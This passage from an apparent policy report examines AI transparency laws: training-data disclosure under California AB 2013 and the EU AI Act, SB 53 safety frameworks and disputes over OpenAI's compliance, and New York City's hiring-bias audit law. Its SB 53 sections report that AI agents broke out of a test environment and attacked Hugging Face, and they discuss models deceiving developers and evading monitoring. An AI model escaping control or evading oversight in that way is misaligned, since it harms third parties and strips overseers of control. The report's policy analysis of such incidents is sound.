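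Developers disclose even less about agents, AI products that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 agents. Developers had published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. A system card for the underlying model doesn't make up for this, because an agent's risks also depend on which accounts and files it can reach and when it has to ask for permission.

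### Training data: asking compared with requiring

Training data is a good subject for comparing voluntary with required disclosure, since the index covers it and California and the EU now have laws on it. Voluntary disclosure of training data has mostly failed. In 2025 the companies averaged 15 percent on the properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 scored zero. They averaged 31 percent on how they acquired it. Google told the researchers that revealing more could help attackers poison its data, and copyright lawsuits give every developer a reason to disclose little.

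California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires disclosures about training data in 12 categories, including the data's sources, its intellectual property status and whether it contains personal information (Morrison Foerster, *California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026). The legislature's stated aim was to let consumers compare competing systems (Jones Day, *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, 2025). But after industry objected during the bill's passage, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range.

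OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published training data disclosures. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the "high-level summary" wording and avoided details of particular datasets. OpenAI wrote that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That might earn the index's point for naming methods of acquisition, but none of the points for naming the largest sources. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube, so consumers can't use it to compare Google products with one another. Anthropic published the most detailed document and tried to cover every category.

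xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against the company, and xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later. The complaint about trade secrets is difficult to take seriously if a paragraph like OpenAI's is enough to comply, since a rival could have guessed nearly all of it.

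The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a standard template in July 2025, and the duty began in August, with fines to follow a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (March 2026) found only a handful of summaries and none from the major developers. Three came from small organisations that already cared about open data, so they are little evidence of whether the law can compel reluctant companies. The assessment did establish, however, that a good summary is feasible.

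By March 2026, the large developers had responded to California's vague law but not to the EU's more demanding one. The most likely reason is that a vague summary takes almost no effort to write, though the EU also could not yet fine anyone. Wan and colleagues designed their new data indicators to match the EU template and predicted that the law would raise scores from 2026 onwards. No new edition of the index has come out to test that prediction.

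The best disclosure so far is voluntary. IBM describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and gives auditors and others access to the data itself, which neither law requires. California's law set a very low minimum for companies that would otherwise have disclosed less.

### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these rest on three mistakes. Two of the paper's ten authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, lead the index and have spent years asking for more disclosure.

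Shen and colleagues call the first mistake the specification gap, meaning that the law requires information that cannot achieve the law's stated goal. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her drawings. A summary saying that the data include copyrighted images would not tell her. She needs membership access, their term for the ability to submit a work and learn whether it is in the dataset. No current policy requires developers to provide this.

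The enforcement gap is that no one has the means both to make companies comply and to check what they write. If the illustrator sued under California's unfair competition law, she might have to show that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose its use of her work, which is much harder than showing that she lost money because of the use itself. Checking is difficult even with access to the training data. An inspector might search for exact matches to a passage, but language models can reproduce a text word for word by combining fragments, even if that text was never in the data.

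Finally, the impact gap is that accurate information may not lead developers to behave better. Customers can put pressure on a developer only if they can switch to another. If every good model was trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects to that has no good alternative.

Defenders of disclosure laws could reply that consumers were never the most important readers. Journalists, rights holders and regulators can use a summary that the public ignores, much as advocacy groups used American mortgage data. Google concedes in its statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information, an admission that a plaintiff's lawyer can quote. Popular AI notes that a summary may give an illustrator a dataset and a collection period to investigate. Shen and colleagues partly agree and recommend writing laws with such intermediaries in mind.

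The other possible reply is that compiling the information can improve conduct even if nobody reads it, as seems to have happened with American water utilities. This argument is weaker for AB 2013, because the utilities had to take measurements, whereas a developer can write that it uses "publicly available data" without examining its files. To get the same effect, legislators need to require figures that a company can produce only by inspecting its data, such as the share from each major source or the number of records containing personal information.

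## California's SB 53: when a company must follow the rules it publishes

AB 2013 lists the facts about training data that developers must disclose, but lets them describe those facts vaguely. California's other main AI transparency law, Senate Bill 53, instead requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. This lets the state enforce the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

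### Who the law covers and what they must report

Coverage depends on the computation used to train a model and on the company's revenue. Under the act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

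The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover bias or privacy.

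| What the company must produce | Which developers | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Review every year; publish changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Anyone |
| Basic report on a new model, such as its intended uses | All | By the day of release | Anyone |
| Summary of the model's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | Large | By the day of release | Anyone |
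| Summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |

The White House and Seoul commitments lacked a release deadline like SB 53's. If SB 53 had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the compute threshold, Google would have broken the law by publishing the model's system card 22 days late. Google's defence that the release was "experimental" would probably have failed. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google had offered this one to all its free users.

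The public will see much less of the last two items in the table. California's public records law does not apply to them, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual totals of incidents, starting in 2027. Companies can also black out trade secrets and security details in their public documents, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

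SB 53 also protects employees who report problems, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify.

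An older California law still protects any employee who reports a violation, so the title of that article is overstated. But employees outside the safety team are not protected when they report a danger that breaks no rule. There may be many such dangers, since SB 53 lets each company choose most of its own rules.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for the smallest of them. A company can incur a penalty if it fails to publish a document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

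### How a company's own rules become binding

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors, protecting model weights and managing the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or require a company to use outside assessors.

If a developer's published framework says that an independent laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, releasing a model without that test violates SB 53. This is true even though the law did not require the company to promise the test.

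The company can still remove the promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Read literally, this lets it change the rule before telling the public. Nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law does not prohibit as long as the company publishes an explanation.

### The allegations against OpenAI

The first allegation under SB 53 also came in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, its safety policy at the time. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released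 the model without them.

OpenAI replied that its policy required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relied on substitutes. A company that writes its own rules can therefore also end up interpreting them and designing the test for whether they apply. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for violating a framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework's wording meant.

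In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. It names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Three of the categories each have a table of capability tiers from 1 to 3. In the table for loss of control, a tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many forms of monitoring, including monitoring of its reasoning trace. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably establish whether the model is evading human control.

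The Midas Project made its second set of allegations in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving any of them a tier in any category. OpenAI said it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

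The strength of this reply depends on the category. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, readers get most of the same information under another name. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family "High" in both areas under the Preparedness Framework. For manipulation, OpenAI had no tier to report, because it calls its approach "exploratory" and has no table for it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation either.

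The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. OpenAI writes in its new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and documents the results in its reports. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of every catastrophic risk assessment it does under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of its assessment of the models for loss of control, unless it never did one, in which case it seems to have broken its own framework.

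OpenAI's best defence is that its framework commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI could also argue that it covered part of the risk by rating each model's capacity for AI self-improvement, which the framework treats as one source of loss of control. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement. But that rating doesn't show whether OpenAI thinks a model can evade monitoring. Readers would most want to know this after July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

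A missing tier might not have changed how OpenAI protected the models. Nolan and Forlini write that the company committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework doesn't list any. In it, OpenAI says only that it tailors its measures to a model's capability and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

No penalty or finding under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that in September the office served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law.

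When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it accused the company of not following its internal policies, which is very close to what SB 53 penalises. Yet the heading of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows only a fine, whereas the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct.

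The two rounds of allegations do show one advantage of publication. The Midas Project, a small non-profit, could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards without any access to the company, and OpenAI had to answer in public. The non-profit cannot take the matter to court, though, because only the Attorney General can sue.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve physical injury or death, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control over a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. An attack that compromises another company's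 computers without hurting anyone meets none of these definitions.

The remaining kind, which requires no injury, is a closer fit. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Agents that escape from a test environment and attack a third party arguably meet this definition, although breaking through a security barrier is not always deceptive. Under the state's narrower reading, a developer can lose control of its agents and have no duty to tell anyone.

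Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. All three disclosures were voluntary, which is a point in favour of voluntary transparency. OpenAI's disclosure offers only limited support, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have revealed it.

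In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. OpenAI's definition of an incident would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent taking over its developer's own computers, which could be an equally serious warning.

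The request is a change from August 2025, when OpenAI (2025) urged the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators adopted a narrow version of the federal part. The Office of Emergency Services can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of California's, but signing the EU code does not count as compliance.

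Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 as well. However, legislators could close the gap over Hugging Face more simply than by returning to SB 1047. They could add serious unauthorised access to other people's computers to the list of critical incidents, with no minimum number of casualties.

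### A compute threshold that capable models can avoid

More computing power may not reliably mean a more capable model, which would weaken the case for a threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

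"Most" implies that Anthropic has trained at least one model above the computing threshold, so it presumably still counts as a frontier developer and needs a framework. But the framework and the reports at release have to cover only frontier models. If a Claude model trained with less computing power got out of control and injured someone, SB 53 would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it to. Anthropic may well keep publishing system cards for these models, but under SB 53 they would be voluntary disclosures that the company could stop making.

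Regulators had expected nearly the opposite problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry, projected that more and more models would exceed a fixed threshold, so regulators would have to oversee many models or raise it. That may still happen. A fixed threshold can cover too many unremarkable models and also miss some of the best ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defended compute as a first filter, advised regulators to update the threshold and use other measures alongside it.

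Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are above the threshold. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude have typically been too high. GPT-5.6 includes two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Unless OpenAI reveals how it trained them, the Midas Project can't know whether SB 53 required a report on either.

Kaplan's post is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would be a poor replacement for compute in SB 53 because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and because, again, only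 the company could measure loss.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The law's whistleblower section already applies to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, however much computing power their training took. If legislators used the same wording for release reports and incidents, perhaps with an exception for models weaker than those already on the market, a company could not leave the law's scope by training more efficiently, although the law would still not cover a company that had never crossed the threshold.

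### Trust, verification and the temptation to promise less

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, make the fullest case for laws of this kind. They argue that if governments act too early, they may fix bad rules in law, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but must disclose evidence that the government can check. Lawmakers can then write better rules. Two of the paper's writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, one to the Office of Emergency Services and one to Anthropic.

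The first half of this argument is convincing, because in 2023 nobody, including the White House, knew enough to write detailed safety standards for models that did not yet exist. But little in SB 53 supports the second half. The law gives no agency the power to inspect a model or a company's test results, and a developer can meet the rule on outside testers by reporting that it used none. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under his general powers, but he says OpenAI answered his with little beyond public information and redacted messages. *Trust but Verify* itself calls on California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

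Critics also worry that if a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Frameworks were weak even before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Repeating the study on the 2026 frameworks, with these scores as a baseline, would be a good test of the critics' prediction.

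OpenAI's new framework offers some support for this. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a promise it could hardly break.

OpenAI has also divided its commitments between two documents. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, while the Frontier Governance Framework focuses on legal obligations. The February dispute was about a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has designated only the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so it can argue that breaking a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework no longer violates the law.

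This matters for the most demanding promises, such as a promise to pause development. After the July attack, safety experts said the models involved might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's internal policies required it to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). The Frontier Governance Framework has no explicit promise to pause. Its closest equivalent is a statement that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable.

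However, the new framework covers loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess, so OpenAI has put at least one additional subject in writing. It is less clear whether OpenAI did any additional safety work, since it says the document describes its current processes. We also can't judge the whole industry from one company's framework, and OpenAI's lawyers might have preferred cautious wording even without SB 53.

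### New York, Illinois and the European code

*Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Faster reports would help the state respond, but only to events that the law defines as incidents.

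The EU has gone further in setting a minimum standard. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the code's requirements with those of SB 53. Signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice, while SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it incorporates standards and best practices. A very weak framework could therefore satisfy SB 53 but not the European code.

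The AI Act's compute threshold is also lower, at a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. A Claude model may therefore need a report in Europe even if it doesn't need one in California.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission has had this power for only four months, which is too short to judge how it will use it.

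OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both California and the EU, but some of its promises to the EU are firmer. OpenAI promises to draft and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the European code, but it makes no such promise for breaches of SB 53.

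## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software

SB 53 does not require developers to use outside testers, but New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such an audit of commercial software, and it began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

### What employers have to do

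The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or screen people for a job or promotion. An auditor with no financial stake in the result must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day.

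The law places these duties on the employer that uses the tool rather than the vendor that built it, mainly because the city has little authority over software companies based elsewhere.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool screens 100 women and 100 men and passes 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. This tool would have to pass 48 women to reach 0.8.

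Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, complies by publishing the figure and can keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but other bodies enforce them. The city council was relying on publicity. It expected applicants to avoid employers with bad figures, and employers to respond by demanding fairer tools from vendors.

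Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers rarely set the cut-off at the median. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the two rates are equal and the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's, and the audit will not show this difference.

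### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large check on compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker would, searching the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then verified the results and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

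The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included some employers the researchers already knew had published an audit, which probably inflated the measured rate. On the other hand, the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If one says that its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight, it needs no audit. Applicants cannot see how recruiters weigh a score, and they have no formal way to challenge the employer's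 claim.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders find no audit or notice but cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law. They list seven possible explanations, which have very different legal consequences.

| Why a searcher finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
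| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is mistaken |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit and chose not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the material somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody outside those companies can tell how many.

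The city chose the narrow definition deliberately. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and read the public comments on the city's draft rules. The city kept the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, as industry groups wanted, despite civil society groups' warnings that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

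Employers whose tools are clearly covered may also prefer not to publish their audits, because an impact ratio of 0.67 on a public website is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was smaller, at $365,000. But even the risk of a small settlement is a reason to withhold a bad audit if an employer expects the city never to fine it for doing so.

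Some employers seem to have reasoned this way. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. The employer may have stopped using the tool, in which case it no longer had to publish the report.

### What the published audits contain

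Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. This gave them 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

In 53 percent of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is surprising because in the earlier study only nine of 386 ratios were that low, and the researchers suspected that employers were publishing mainly favourable results. The two figures are closer than they look, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is included in the 53 percent if any one of them is low. Still, a good number of employers evidently do publish unfavourable results. All the low ratios concerned race, or race and sex together.

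The larger problem is that many of the ratios are unreliable. 83 percent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.83, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If those 50 are all women and the tool rejected them, the women's pass rate is 50 out of 150 and the ratio is only 0.56. If they are all women and the tool passed them, the ratio is 1.11. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 percent, which is still too high for a reader to rely on a published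 ratio of 0.85.

The rules also let an auditor combine data from different employers and different jobs. Suppose a tool passes 10 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men for engineering jobs, and 20 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men for clerical jobs. Within each job, one sex passes at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. In the combined data, 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men pass, so the ratio is 1.0. A Stanford study described in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) found that real tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

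Combined data also make it hard to tell which employer's hiring an audit describes. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results appear to come from the same analysis.

When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use "test data", as auditors did for 16 percent of the reports. In one such audit, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results measured nothing about the tool. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

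Auditors have plenty of discretion even with real data. One told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely mentions sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows that give an excellent result. Another had a client that kept no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some companies had another of their own departments do early audits, reasoning that this made the audits independent. Vendors have no duties under the law and were often reluctant to hand over data.

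A reader who sees only an audit's conclusion can easily be misled. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm failed a tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

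The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department had not checked whether complaints were reaching it. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department.

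Better call handling would not have solved the problem, because applicants can complain only if they know the employer used a covered tool, and they would normally learn this from the notice. An employer that ignores the law sends no notice, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, and some may fall outside the law's scope. But both reviews used the companies' published material, so a lack of legal powers can't explain the difference. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

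The city accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could be the most useful change, because an investigator who watches recruiters at work can judge whether a score affects hiring as little as the employer claims.

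Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In February 2026, the department announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them in a campaign against predatory practices (DCWP, 2026). It can evidently examine a whole industry without waiting for complaints. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in a speech that autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws.

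No fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement was supposed to begin.

### Whether the audits changed any tool

No vendor is known to have changed a hiring tool because of an audit under this law, whereas measured changes followed audits of face analysis and of Meta's advertising. Some vendors may have made changes without announcing them, but the published audits could hardly show it. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a different ratio in the second year came from a new model, a new group of applicants or a different choice of data. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier figures.

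There is better evidence that some employers changed their practices. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants are better off, because the human recruiters who replace the software may be more biased, and the law doesn't require audits of them.

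Some auditors also told Groves and colleagues that the audits made clients think about their software for the first time. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, saying they first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Having to measure seems to have helped American water utilities, which can repair their own pipes. By contrast, an employer that finds a ratio of 0.67 can change its cut-off or cancel the contract, but only the vendor can retrain the model.

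How much auditing itself is to blame is debatable. The audits had serious technical faults, and an auditor whom the employer chooses and pays has little reason to look hard for problems. Yet more than half of the published audits contained a ratio that would justify further investigation, which the law did not require. The city's rules also permitted many of the technical faults, including combined data and the median test. The law's scope, lack of a standard and enforcement therefore account for most of the failure.

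The order in which the city fixed these problems would matter. If it only set a minimum ratio of 0.8, employers with the worst tools would have an even stronger reason to declare themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues would first widen the definition to any system that gives job seekers a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool. With both changes, an employer with no audit in the register would either not be using scoring software or be breaking the law.

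The present exemption rewards employers for relying less on software. But the city has no good way to check whether they really do, and because the exemption is easy to claim, dishonest employers will claim it as well as honest ones. The obvious objection to ending the exemption is cost, since employers whose recruiters barely glance at a score would also have to pay for an audit.

Other states have borrowed parts of the idea but left out the audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent, a kind of standard that Local Law 144 lacks. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027. Washington Legal Foundation points out that courts there will be able to consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools and reduces the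 risk that an honest test will help only the applicant suing them. But neither state requires testing, so an employer can still wait until an applicant sues before testing for bias.

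## Audits of face analysis and of Meta's advertising

New York City required no particular result from its bias audits, and the audits rarely showed whether a hiring tool had changed. In two other cases, researchers measured change directly. They tested commercial face-labelling software before and after publishing its error rates, and they compared ads on Meta's platforms with and without a remedy the company had adopted under a court settlement.

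### Gender Shades and its follow-up

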